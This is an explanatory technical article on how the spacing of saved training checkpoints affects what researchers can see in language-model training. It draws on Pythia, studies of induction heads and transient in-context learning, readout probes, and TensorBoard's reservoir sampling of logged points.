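Scanning more finely can move the first crossing earlier but never later, because the scan still includes the original points. But a single chance reading can then be mistaken for the crossing. Billa's rule of requiring three consecutive checkpoints guards against this.

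### What thinning costs

The surgical-video scores from *Loss Knows Best* put a number on the cost of saving fewer checkpoints. In that experiment, a network learns to recognise seven phases of an operation, and the software saves a checkpoint after each pass through the training videos. Every checkpoint then evaluates separate test videos, some of which have deliberately wrong labels. A frame's score is its average loss over all E checkpoints,

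(1/E)·(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_E),

and a high score suggests a wrong label. Detection is measured by the chance that a wrongly labelled frame scores higher than a correctly labelled one, so guessing gives 50.

| Checkpoints used | Detection score | Share of the advantage over guessing that remains |
|---|---|---|
| All | 92.0 | 100% |
| Every second | 89.1 | 93% |
| Every tenth | 85.7 | 85% |

Removing nine out of ten checkpoints therefore reduces the advantage by only 15%. An average over a few checkpoints still shows a lasting rise in the loss, but with more noise.

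A rise at a single checkpoint would remain visible after the same thinning only 10% of the time. The video experiment doesn't test this case, because its score averages over training, so it responds mainly to lasting differences. Its mild losses from thinning indicate fairly well how thinning affects the measurement of a slow trend, such as BERT's gains on named entities after step 100,000, but not whether thinned checkpoints can show which of two changes a few thousand steps apart came first.

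## Pythia: what 154 checkpoints per model made visible

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built Pythia for studies of how language models develop. Its checkpoints begin at the first training step, whereas the MultiBERTs leave a gap of 20,000 steps at the start of training. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text, and once on a copy without near-duplicates. All models trained on the same version of the Pile received the same data in the same order, and a public tool reproduces the exact batch for any step.

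Other model families had far fewer public checkpoints at the time. Biderman and colleagues counted 30 for GPT-Neo, 8 for BLOOM and 2 for OPT, using the model with the fewest in each family.

### Ten doublings, then every thousand steps

Each Pythia training step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens. A run lasts 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens. The 154 checkpoints are the untrained network, ten checkpoints at steps that double from 1 to 512, and one checkpoint every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 onward.

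| Step | Tokens so far | Share of the run | Steps to the next checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 million | 0.0007% | 1 |
| 64 | 134 million | 0.04% | 64 |
| 512 | 1.1 billion | 0.4% | 488 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 0.7% | 1,000 |
| 2,000 | 4.2 billion | 1.4% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 billion | 2.1% | 1,000 |

Only one checkpoint lies between steps 512 and 2,000. An event that lasts 300 steps always contains a checkpoint if it starts before step 512, but after step 1,000 it usually falls between two checkpoints. A logarithmic axis makes the wider gaps hard to notice, because the points at 512, 1,000 and 2,000 look as evenly spaced as the doublings before them.

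The first version of Pythia had no checkpoints at step 0 or at the ten doubling steps. Biderman and colleagues added them when they retrained the whole suite with more consistent settings, and they replaced the first version on 31 March 2023.

### Token frequencies first, then pairs

The added checkpoints soon revealed a transient effect. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models first learn how common each token is and only later which tokens tend to follow which. They counted single tokens and pairs of neighbouring tokens in the Pile and used the counts to generate two kinds of artificial text. Each token is drawn at random according to its overall frequency in unigram text, and depends only on the token before it in bigram text.

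They then measured the loss of every Pythia checkpoint on these texts. A model that has learned only token frequencies predicts unigram text as well as possible. Once it learns more about real language, it gives more probability to tokens that would fit in a sentence, so its loss on unigram text can rise.

On unigram and bigram text, the loss fell steeply to a low point between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again. The low point came earlier for unigram text. On text generated from longer sequences of tokens, the loss never rose, although for sequences of three it levelled off at about the same stage.

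The order agrees with earlier work on other models. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021), Chang and Bergen found that models' predictions first approached the unigram frequencies, then moved away from them while still approaching the bigram probabilities, and finally moved away from those too.

The first version of Pythia would have hidden all of this. Its earliest checkpoints came after the low point, around when the loss peaked again, so the curve would have shown only a decline. Adding only a checkpoint of the untrained network would not have helped, because the loss starts high and the curve would have fallen from step 0 onwards.

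Even the full schedule gives only rough dates. The range from step 64 to step 256 contains three checkpoints, and the later peak appears at only one. If the reading at step 1,000 is higher than those at steps 512 and 2,000, a curve with one peak could have reached it anywhere between 512 and 2,000.

Belrose and colleagues also checked whether the warm-up of the learning rate, which controls the size of the weight updates, affected the curve's shape. They trained versions of the 14-million-parameter and 70-million-parameter models with a warm-up of 14,300 steps, ten times the usual length, and found no consistent change.

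They attribute the second decline to in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. After enough random tokens, a model can adjust to not reading ordinary sentences. To test this, they measured how the 12-billion-parameter model's loss changed from the start to the end of a text, but only at six checkpoints. On unigram text, some in-context learning was present by step 1,000 and more appeared after step 8,000. On bigram text, it appeared only after step 8,000, although the average loss had started to fall again much earlier.

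Belrose and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational. Pythia has six more checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 8,000, so measuring all six could show whether in-context learning begins when the loss turns downwards.

### Induction heads and the gap after step 1,000

A more specific form of in-context learning comes from induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" comes up again, an induction head makes "Lovelace" more likely. This takes two heads in different layers. The first adds information about the preceding token to each position. The second uses this to find where the current token appeared before and copies the token that came next. An ordinary transformer with a single layer therefore can't form induction heads.

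For *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied 34 transformers, including one-layer models and much larger ones. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In models with more than one layer, this difference was below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. By about 5 billion tokens it had reached roughly 0.4, where it stayed for the rest of the run. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the training loss briefly fell faster.

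The evidence that induction heads cause the improvement in in-context learning is strongest in small models. Removing these heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture so that induction heads could form in a single layer. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and models with more layers developed it earlier in training than they had without the change.

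Sparse checkpoints make the case weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues saved dozens of snapshots of each small model but had only 15 for each large one, and they list this among their reasons for caution.

If those 15 points were evenly spaced, each would be 7% of the run from the next. The whole change, which happens 1 to 2% of the way through training in large models, would fall between the first two. If each point came after twice as much training as the one before, a window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens would usually contain just one. Neither schedule could show whether the heads formed shortly before or shortly after in-context learning improved.

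At Pythia's batch size, the same window runs from about step 1,190 to step 2,380 and contains only one checkpoint, at step 2,000. If the climb from 10% to 90% takes the whole window and follows a logistic curve, up to 73% of the rise can occur between two checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. Pythia's checkpoints could therefore show that the heads were absent at one point and present soon after, but not much about how they formed.

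This conversion assumes that Pythia develops at the same token counts as the models Olsson and colleagues studied, although its data and training settings differ. A single point in training is also unlikely to fit all Pythia sizes, since the larger models in Baherwani and colleagues' runs learned to continue repeated sequences earlier on average.

A researcher could fill the gap by resuming training at step 1,000 and saving every 20 steps until step 3,000. That would produce 100 checkpoints with 1.4% of the computation of a full run. Resuming a run requires the weights and the optimizer state, the running averages that the training software uses to calculate each update. Biderman and colleagues resumed training from a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end to study gender bias. They used the same text but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones, which reduced the models' gender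 bias on the tests they used.

### Information that the outputs do not yet show

A model's answers depend on its last layer as well as on what it has worked out before that layer. A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers h, called the hidden state. A final matrix, the readout, has one row w for each token in the vocabulary, and the score of a token is h·w. Between two checkpoints, this score changes by

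Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw,

where Δ marks the change in each quantity. An answer can therefore improve because the hidden state changed, because the readout changed, or because both did.

He, Shen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Learning to Read Out* that dating learning by a model's outputs may show when the readout learned to express information rather than when the model acquired it. One of their tests uses phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet", after which the model should score "are" higher than "is". They compared the model's choices with those of a linear probe trained to tell from the hidden state whether the subject is singular or plural.

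At step 512, a probe on Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model was right 93% of the time, while the model's own choices were at chance. By step 2,000, both were right every time. He and colleagues note that the checkpoints can't show how long the delay lasted, because the outputs had already improved at step 1,000. The delay was very short if the probe's accuracy rose just before step 512 and the outputs improved just after, but it could also have lasted several hundred steps.

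Sometimes the difference between probe accuracy and output accuracy remained. For sentences such as "The author that admires the senators likes", a probe on the 1-billion-parameter model was already perfect at step 512, but the model's outputs were only 79% correct at the end of training. For the choice between "himself" and "herself", the probe and the outputs improved together.

A successful probe shows only that the information can be extracted from the hidden state. The probe is trained on correct labels and can use a direction that the rest of the model ignores, so the checkpoint at which it first succeeds isn't necessarily the one at which the model starts using the grammatical information.

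The readout also can't be the only reason for the delay at step 512. He and colleagues combined the hidden states from that step with readouts from other checkpoints, and even the best intermediate readout stayed at chance. The hidden states had to change before any of these readouts could use them.

The evidence for a slow readout is better for ordinary next-token prediction, but the size of the effect depends on the language. Replacing the readout at step 256 with the one from step 1,000 reduced the 1-billion-parameter model's loss by 1.50 nats on Wikipedia text in nine languages. English made up only 2.3% of this test, although Pythia's training text is mostly English. On the English part, even the best replacement reduced the loss by only 0.05 nats, so the readout seems to have been nearly as good as it could be for those hidden states.

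He and colleagues also tested the effect of the readout directly by training 31-million-parameter models that differed only in the readout's learning rate. With four times the normal rate, the validation loss at step 128 was 1.20 nats lower than with the normal rate. With a quarter of the normal rate, the outputs took longer to catch up with a probe that predicted how common the next token would be. When training ended after 10 billion tokens, all the models' losses were within 0.06 nats of each other, so a comparison at step 128 would have been misleading about which settings led to a better model. They ran each setting only once, and the readout makes up about 42% of these models' parameters, compared with about 10% in the 1-billion Pythia.

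### When the readout itself changes

To find out when the readout changes most, He and colleagues described its rows at 32 checkpoints as combinations of shared directions, which they call features. A feature can grow, fade or rotate during training. They looked for the period when several kinds of change were strongest together, and compared the result with versions in which they had shifted the timing of each kind of change separately.

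In Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, the strongest period was from step 512 to about step 1,600, or 0.4 to 1.1% of the way through training. It stood out from the shifted versions in all three models. In OLMo 2 7B, another open model, the strongest period was from step 9,000 to step 28,000, but it didn't clearly stand out (p = 0.12).

These figures do not show how long the reorganisation lasted. Pythia has no checkpoint at step 1,600, so the end of the period falls somewhere between steps 1,000 and 2,000. In both families, the period ends at about 3.1 times the step at which it begins, which suggests that the method determined the period's width.

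Pythia's normal warm-up also ends in that gap, at step 1,430, and the window for induction heads begins there too if Olsson and colleagues' dates apply. The order of these three events can't be determined from the released checkpoints. Halving the warm-up in the 31-million-parameter models did not visibly change the timing of the readout's features, but the checkpoints around the usual peak were saved at doublings of the step count, so a small shift could have gone unnoticed.

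In a separate test, He and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise 35 categories of words, such as words for animals, from the readout rows of the 160-million-parameter model. All 35 became recognisable early in training, by step 1,000, and 33 improved most between steps 128 and 1,000.

Including the early checkpoints also changed which features He and colleagues found. In the 1-billion-parameter model, 24% of features peaked early and then faded. When they repeated the analysis without the first nine of the 32 checkpoints, starting at step 256, this share fell to 0.02%.

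### A late "phase change" at six checkpoints

The original Pythia paper also reports a change much later in training. Biderman and colleagues asked whether models do better on problems whose numbers or names occur often in the training text. They report "a significant phase change" after step 65,000, 45% of the way through the run, from which point accuracy depends on term frequency in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. Smaller models mostly show no such link.

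For multiplication, the Pythia paper compared accuracy on the 10% most common numbers with accuracy on the 10% rarest. The table shows the difference in percentage points when the prompt contains four solved examples.

| Step | 160 million | 1 billion | 2.8 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
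| 91,000 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

Large and small models clearly differ, but these numbers do not show a sudden change after step 65,000. That step is 40% of the way from the first row to the last, so growth at a constant rate would be 40% complete by then. The 2.8-billion-parameter model had completed 41% of its growth between those rows, and the 12-billion-parameter model had completed 54%.

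The claim also covers addition and trivia questions, which the paper plots instead of tabulating, so a sharper change may have occurred on those tasks. For multiplication, though, the "phase change" looks like a false transition. The table's rows are 26,000 steps apart, and Pythia has 25 more checkpoints in each gap. Testing those between steps 65,000 and 91,000 would show whether anything unusual happened in that interval.

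The effect also depends on the prompt. Without solved examples, the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers in the 2.8-billion-parameter model never exceeded 10.8 points and ended at 4.0. A model that gets few answers right can't have a large gap, so part of the gap's growth may come from the model getting better at multiplication.

### What repeats across seeds

Belrose and colleagues repeated their measurements with ten seeds for each of the three smallest models they used and five for the 410-million-parameter model. The seed had very little effect on when the losses on artificial text fell and rose. *PolyPythias*, which covers fifty training runs, found similar consistency for core language skills, though it also looks at outlier runs.

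Such consistency makes it less likely that a transition in one run was due to chance, but it doesn't help pinpoint when the transition happened. All runs have checkpoints at the same steps, so if a change always happens at step 1,400, ten runs give the same two checkpoints on either side of it as one run does.

Timing that varied more between runs would be more useful here. If it varies by a few hundred steps, and three of ten runs have passed the change by step 1,000 and all ten by step 2,000, the change probably tends to happen soon after step 1,000. The variation that Baherwani and colleagues found in when models learn to continue repeated sequences could help narrow down the timing without new checkpoints.

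### Coverage in other public suites

He et al. explain why they chose Pythia and OLMo 2 over several other suites. Most of this comparison is based on their list.

| Suite | Available checkpoints | Number between steps 512 and 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Step 0, doublings to 512, then every 1,000 steps | 1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Earliest one used is at step 150 | At least 5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | None between steps 0 and 1,000, then about every 4 billion tokens | 1 |
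| TinyLlama | First at step 5,000, or 10 billion tokens | 0 |
| SmolLM3 | Every 40,000 steps, or about 94 billion tokens | 0 |
| Amber | 360 files, numbered 000 to 359 | Unclear, because the numbers are not steps |

OLMo 2 is the best of these suites for the part of training where Pythia has few checkpoints. He et al. used its checkpoints at steps 600, 700, 850, 900 and 1,000. Pythia is much better for the first 100 steps, and it is the only suite in the table that combines dense early checkpoints with many model sizes trained on the same data in the same order. Steps aren't fully comparable between suites because batch sizes differ.

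Newer suites, including SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and the Tri family, all from 2025, have not improved on Pythia's early coverage. The Tri family's checkpoints are far apart, and a Pythia run saved at SmolLM3's spacing would have only three trained checkpoints. Amber's checkpoints, if evenly spaced, would be about 0.3% of the run apart, which is close enough to track slow changes but not Pythia's low point at steps 64 to 256.

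### Studies that skip most of the checkpoints

He and colleagues analysed only 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used 27. The 27 include all the early doublings, then steps 1,000, 3,000 and 13,000, and one checkpoint every 10,000 steps after that.

They measured the probability each model assigned to correct word forms, such as "books" after "I love", compared with incorrect ones, such as "book". In Pythia, the probability of correct forms began to rise before 100 million tokens and levelled off somewhere between 1 and 10 billion. Only three of the selected checkpoints fall between 1 and 10 billion tokens, at steps 512, 1,000 and 3,000, compared with five in the full suite.

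They also compared the models' internal representations of words during training with their final state. The representations began to move towards that state well after 1 billion tokens and settled after 100 billion. The missing checkpoints don't affect the main conclusion, that models learn word forms before their representations of meaning settle, because the token counts for the two differ by a factor of ten or more. The same checkpoints would be a poor choice for studying induction heads, since the whole window from step 1,190 to step 2,380 falls between two of them.

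Shirin Abkenar and colleagues could not observe the start of the rise in Olmo 3 because its developers released no checkpoint that early.

### A faulty file that looks like a transient

One released checkpoint of the 1-billion-parameter model, at step 116,000, seems to be wrong. He and colleagues noticed this when they combined hidden states from step 47,000 with readouts from later steps. The loss was 2.50 nats with the readout from step 102,000, 5.55 with that from step 116,000 and 2.95 with that from step 130,000. Hidden states from the end of training gave the same pattern, with losses of 1.93, 4.06 and 1.78.

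The hidden states were the same in each comparison, so the problem must lie in the readout from step 116,000. The 160-million-parameter model had no similar problem at that step. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* also excludes a checkpoint of the 1-billion-parameter model, presumably the same one, as wrong at the source.

On a plot, this error would look just like a transient. In the selection that He and colleagues used, the neighbouring checkpoints on each side are 14,000 steps away, so judging from the plot alone, an event could have lasted almost 28,000 steps. Testing the released checkpoints at steps 115,000 and 117,000 would narrow this maximum to less than 2,000 steps. The training log is another check, because a real change of several nats in the readout's performance should also appear in the loss recorded at the time.

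### Checkpoints from an unfinished run

*EvoLM* (2025) found that checkpoints from the middle of a run perform worse than models whose training was planned to end after the same number of tokens.

The learning rate is a likely reason. In Pythia, it falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of its maximum by the end of the run. Halfway through, after 150 billion tokens, it is still at about 55% of the maximum. In a run planned for 150 billion tokens, it would already have fallen to a tenth, and the smaller updates near the end usually help a model reach a lower loss.

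Pythia's checkpoints therefore show when an ability appeared in a particular 300-billion-token run. They are less suited to estimating how many tokens a model needs to acquire it, since a shorter run with its own complete learning-rate schedule might need fewer. An improvement late in the run may also come partly from the falling learning rate, not just the additional text.

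## In-context learning that appears and then fades

A language model can name the capital of France because training stored the answer in its weights. Researchers call this use of stored answers in-weights learning. If a prompt gives invented words with invented translations, the model has to work from the prompt instead, which is the in-context learning described in the previous section. Some tasks allow both, and a model can switch from one to the other during training while still answering the training questions correctly.

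Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, built a task that makes such a switch visible. It uses Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters with 20 images of each. A training sequence shows the model eight labelled images, then a ninth whose label it has to predict. Three of the eight show the same character as the ninth, and three show a second character. The main experiment used 1,600 characters, each with a fixed label, so the model can predict the label either by finding a matching image and copying its label or by memorising every character's label and ignoring the other images.

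Two tests distinguish these solutions. The in-context test shows the model four images of each of two characters and randomly labels one character 0 and the other 1, so memorised labels are useless and guessing gives 50% accuracy. In the in-weights test, none of the labelled images show the character the model must identify, so only labels memorised during training help.

### Training a hundred times longer

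In 2022, Stephanie Chan and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer for 500,000 steps, stopping before its in-context ability peaked. Singh and colleagues trained the same model with the same settings for up to 50 million steps, with 32 sequences per step.

In-context accuracy peaked some time after step 500,000, then slowly declined to near 50%, which on this test means the ability had disappeared. The paper plots the peak but doesn't give its exact step or height. Both seeds showed the same pattern. Accuracy on the in-weights test rose slowly and the training loss kept falling, so the training log showed no sign of the decline.

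The decline depended more on the data than on the depth of the network:

- With more characters, the peak was higher and the decline slower.
- With 20 images per character instead of 10, the peak was higher but the decline faster.
- When some characters were moderately more common than others, the peak came much later. When the imbalance was extreme, the ability never appeared.

### Three observers of the same run

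| Observer | What the in-context test shows | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at the peak | A rise from 50% to the highest value | The model has learned to use the prompt, and the ability will last |
| Tests only the final model | About 50% | The model memorised the labels and never learned to use the prompt |
| Tests throughout | A rise and a slow fall | The ability is temporary, and the best checkpoint for it lies in the middle of the run |

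Denser checkpoints wouldn't help the first observer, because in-context learning fades after the last one. The second observer's conclusion is wrong but plausible, because memorising is enough to solve the training task.

The third observer needs few checkpoints. In a smaller version of the experiment from 2025, the in-context strategy and its successor coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, a period of some 530,000 steps. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar task with 40 million training steps and a checkpoint every 50,000 steps, plus extra ones at powers of two from step 64. At least ten of those checkpoints would fall within such a period. By the formula for missed transients, even a checkpoint every 500,000 steps would catch it. A transient this long is therefore easier to miss by stopping observation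 early or looking only at the end of training than by leaving moderate gaps between checkpoints.

The choice of test also affects whether a decline in in-context learning is visible. Singh and colleagues swapped the training labels of the two characters in the prompt, so the model's answer showed whether it used the prompt or the labels it had memorized in training. In short runs with 12,800 characters, this test already showed a decline while the ordinary in-context test did not.

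### From a general solution to a specialised one

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied a similar change in a setting where both solutions have exact formulas. A task is a list t of eight numbers. Each sequence contains 16 pairs (x, y), where x is also a list of eight numbers and y is t·x plus noise with variance σ² = 0.125. The model predicts each y from its x and the pairs before it. Each training sequence uses one of M fixed tasks, drawn from a Gaussian distribution.

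The general solution is ridge regression, which estimates the task as

(XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹XᵀY,

where X and Y hold the pairs so far. It works for any task from the distribution. The specialised solution estimates the task as a weighted average of the M training tasks, in which task tₘ has a weight proportional to

exp(−Σ(y − tₘ·x)² / 2σ²).

The sum runs over the same pairs, so training tasks that fit them well get most of the weight. This weighting gives the lowest possible expected error on the training tasks, but it does worse on a new task because it can only mix tasks from the training set.

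Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters for 150,000 steps each, using many different values of M, and measured their error on new tasks throughout training.

| Training tasks | Error on new tasks | Step with the lowest error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 8 | Dips partway towards the general solution, then rises | 1,360 to 1,860 |
| 16 to 46 | Falls towards the general solution's level, then rises to the specialised one's | 2,570 to 3,300 |
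| 64 to 128 | Same | 9,200 to 14,700 |
| 182 to 256 | Falls, then rises only part of the way | 24,900 to 29,700 |
| 362 or more | Falls and stays near the general solution's level | 28,300 or later |

With four tasks or fewer, the model went straight to the specialised solution. With 1,024 tasks or more (the last row), the lowest point comes between step 138,000 and the end of the run, and doesn't mark a change of direction.

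"Stays" in the last row means until step 150,000, so Carroll and colleagues may have stopped too early to see a fade in these models. All the turning points in the other rows come before step 50,000, while the learning rate was still rising, so a different warm-up might well move them.

### Dating a turning point

Carroll and colleagues date the turn by the checkpoint with the lowest error on new tasks. On a raw curve, chance strongly influences which checkpoint that is. If a curve were flat apart from independent noise, about a third of its points would be lower than both neighbours, so the 2,203 checkpoints they used from each run would give more than 700 local minima.

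They therefore smooth the curve with a Gaussian kernel before looking for the minimum. The smoothed value at point i is a weighted average in which point j has a weight proportional to

exp(−(i − j)² / (2·20²)).

The kernel has a standard deviation of 20, with no unit stated. The unit is probably checkpoints, because checkpoints are roughly 20 to 80 steps apart around most of the turning points, and a kernel of 20 steps would do little smoothing there.

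Such a kernel reduces independent noise to about 12% of its size. It also weights earlier and later points equally, so it doesn't delay the curve as an exponential moving average does. If a parabolic curve rises by one standard deviation of the noise within 50 checkpoints of its minimum, the lowest raw point is typically about 20 checkpoints from the true minimum, and the lowest smoothed point is about 5 away.

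The smoothed date isn't exact. If the error falls steeply and rises slowly, smoothing moves the minimum a little later. The kernel also covers more training where checkpoints are further apart, with a standard deviation of about 470 steps near step 2,570 and 1,600 near step 29,700. The 120-step gap between the dates for 32 and 46 tasks means little because each date comes from a single run. The dates for 16 and 256 tasks differ more than tenfold, which is much too large a difference for smoothing to explain.

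The same kernel would reduce a spike at a single checkpoint to 2% of its height. Carroll and colleagues publish the raw curves beside the smoothed ones, so readers can check whether smoothing removed anything important. Smoothing suits their purpose because they want to date a change that lasts thousands of steps.

Carroll and colleagues also looked for the change without using either formula, by applying principal component analysis to all the models' predictions on the same 512 sequences. With intermediate numbers of tasks, the models' paths bent towards the general solution before turning away. Principal component analysis can produce similar bends from a random walk, so they trust these bends only because the error on new tasks changed direction at the same time. Evenly spaced checkpoints gave rather different paths from logarithmically spaced ones.

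### Why the ability fades

The 2023 experiments suggested that the two solutions compete for capacity in the network. Wider networks lost the in-context ability more slowly, and a moderate penalty on large weights seemed to keep it from fading for as long as the runs lasted.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, examined the change in a two-layer transformer. The model ended up with a hybrid strategy that recalls the character's label from its weights but works only if that label appears somewhere in the prompt. The model was right 98.7% of the time when the prompt paired the correct label with the wrong image (guessing would give 50%), but it did barely better than chance when the label was missing.

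To locate the change, they combined layers from different checkpoints of the same run. After the initial plateau, replacing an earlier checkpoint's second layer with the final one hardly affected its behaviour, so the switch had to come from the first layer. The attention heads there had changed from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. Both strategies used the second layer, which contains the induction heads.

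The in-context and hybrid strategies share the second layer, which helps to explain why the in-context strategy appears at all. On data that only the in-context strategy could solve, a new network made little progress, but it learned quickly when given the finished second layer from an ordinary run. Second layers from a run that allowed only the hybrid strategy also helped if they were saved between 9.8 million and 31.5 million sequences into training. Singh and colleagues found these limits by binary search, which needs few tests but assumes that the useful checkpoints form one unbroken stretch.

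When the prompt contained the exact image that the model had to label, matching became easier, and the in-context ability showed no sign of fading in either the small network or a 12-layer one.

For linear regression, Carroll and colleagues offer a more general explanation, borrowed from Bayesian statistics. After n examples, the theory scores each solution by approximately

n·ℓ + λ·log n,

where ℓ is its loss and λ its complexity, and the lowest score wins. The first term grows faster, so a simple solution can win early and a more accurate, more complex one later. More training tasks make the specialised solution's advantage in loss smaller and its complexity greater, which delays the switch.

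The measured losses fit this account, but the complexity estimates unexpectedly stop rising once there are more than 32 tasks. The theory also predicts that every model will eventually leave the general solution, but some stayed there. Carroll and colleagues don't know whether those models lacked capacity or training time, or whether ordinary training departs from the Bayesian theory at this point.

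In-context learning may rise and fall without competing circuits. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, found the same pattern in kernel regression, a method with fixed features and no attention heads. As the number of training examples grows, the method first learns the average training task, then simple statistics sufficient to approximate ridge regression, and finally the finer statistics that identify individual training tasks. On this account, the general solution is an intermediate stage in learning the specialised one. Their experiments use up to 50,000 examples, and the curves beyond that are theoretical predictions.

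Turnbull and Simon also trained transformers on tasks from which they had removed the finer statistics. This substantially delayed memorisation, even though the number of tasks stayed the same. The number of tasks in Carroll and colleagues' experiment may therefore matter mainly because a larger random set more closely resembles the Gaussian distribution it came from.

### Has a large language model lost the ability?

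The 2023 study did not test large language models. Singh and colleagues suggested that natural language delays the loss because it has many different words, some far more common than others. None of the studies below shows a large language model gaining a general ability to learn from examples and then permanently losing it.

The closest evidence of a lasting loss concerns unfamiliar words. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) replaced the noun and adjective in sentences such as "The dog is happy" with random vectors, then tested whether a probe could tell the noun from the adjective using the network's activity. In the MultiBERTs, the probe's accuracy rose sharply early in training but was back at chance by the end. Pythia's 1.4-billion-parameter model also lost the ability. The early MultiBERTs checkpoints are 20,000 steps apart, so accuracy may have peaked higher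 between them. A model that loses this ability can still learn from examples that use familiar words.

*ICLEval* (2024) reports that Baichuan2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, acquired its in-context ability early in training. Its ability to infer a rule from examples kept improving after about 200 billion tokens, but very slowly.

Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) can change how much a model relies on in-context versus in-weights learning. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that fine-tuning a large language model on different collections of prompts produced in-context and in-weights behaviour similar to that of the paper's small models. In *Contrast Matters* (2026), a measure of in-context learning fell quickly when the fine-tuning prompts contained randomly chosen examples.

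*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports drops in accuracy that soon reversed during the main training run. One test gives three arithmetic problems whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, then asks for 68 − 60. A model that continues the sequence answers 4 instead of 8. OLMo3-32B scored 81% on this test after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its results on standard benchmarks stayed stable.

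The swings also appeared in the probabilities of the answers, so all-or-nothing scoring didn't create them. But when the model fails this test, it still uses the prompt, only in the wrong way. A test closer to the Omniglot experiments uses examples that swap the labels of positive and negative film reviews. There, too, models switched repeatedly between following the prompt and following what they had memorised.

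Detecting these short losses depends much more on the gaps between checkpoints than on when the run ends. Checkpoints at only 2.17 and 2.21 trillion tokens would have shown an almost flat line.

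## Training dashboards: peaks that disappear from the plot

A measurement can also go missing after it is saved. In *Torch.utils.tensorboard adding images with step*, a forum user describes logging the same set of images after every epoch and viewing them in TensorBoard, TensorFlow's dashboard program. After about 15 epochs, TensorBoard showed only some of the logged steps, including 4 and 8. After more than 30 epochs, those two had disappeared as well. TensorBoard normally works this way, though the user wondered whether it was a bug. Loss curves lose points in the same way.

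### A sample that gets thinner as the run goes on

TensorBoard keeps only a limited number of points per curve in memory and picks them by reservoir sampling, which draws a uniform random sample of size k from a stream without knowing its final length (Apache DataSketches). This suits a training run, which may still be in progress when someone opens the dashboard.

The code from TensorFlow (2015) works as follows:

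1. Keep the first k points.
2. When point number n arrives, with n greater than k, draw a random whole number from 0 to n − 1.
3. If the number is below k, delete the kept point at that position and add the new point at the end.
4. Otherwise, overwrite the most recent kept point with the new one.

The latest point is therefore always on the plot. When the nth point arrives, each older point on the plot is removed with probability k/n × 1/k = 1/n, so it survives with probability (n − 1)/n. If an older point is on the plot when the run has logged a points, the product of these survival probabilities gives it a probability of a/b of still being there at b points.

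Suppose someone checks a reward curve in the evening, when the run has logged 10,000 points, and sees two peaks, each a single logged point. By the next morning the run has logged 60,000 points. Each peak has a 17% chance of still being on the plot, and there is a 69% chance that both are gone.

A peak that someone sees as it happens is even less likely to stay on the plot. With k = 1,000, a spike at step 20,000 is shown while it is the latest point, but it has only a 5% chance of staying when the next point arrives. If it does stay, it has a 14% chance of lasting until step 143,000, the length of a Pythia run. Overall, the chance that a point is on the final plot is about (k − 1)/n, wherever it fell in the run.

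*The TensorBoard Scalars plugin* (TensorFlow, 2017), the code that serves loss curves to the browser, sets k to 1,000 points per curve by default. The much faster loader introduced in TensorBoard 2.5.0 still uses a reservoir. According to the loader's design document, *RustBoard* (wchargin, 2020), the program discards the vast majority of the data it reads, either immediately or later. If a run logs its loss at each of 143,000 steps, a one-step spike appears on the final plot 0.7% of the time, and at least one point from a ten-step spike appears 6.8% of the time.

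A spike that remains in the plot looks too wide. The plotted points are on average 143 steps apart and joined by straight lines, so a one-step spike appears as a triangle almost 300 steps wide.

Reloading the log doesn't bring back the missing steps either, because the TensorFlow code starts the random numbers for every curve from the same seed, so the same log always gives the same sample. The curves for the loss and the gradient norm (the size of the slope that training follows) are also missing the same steps if a run logs both equally often. Comparing runs of equal length doesn't give independent chances of seeing an event that always happens at the same step.

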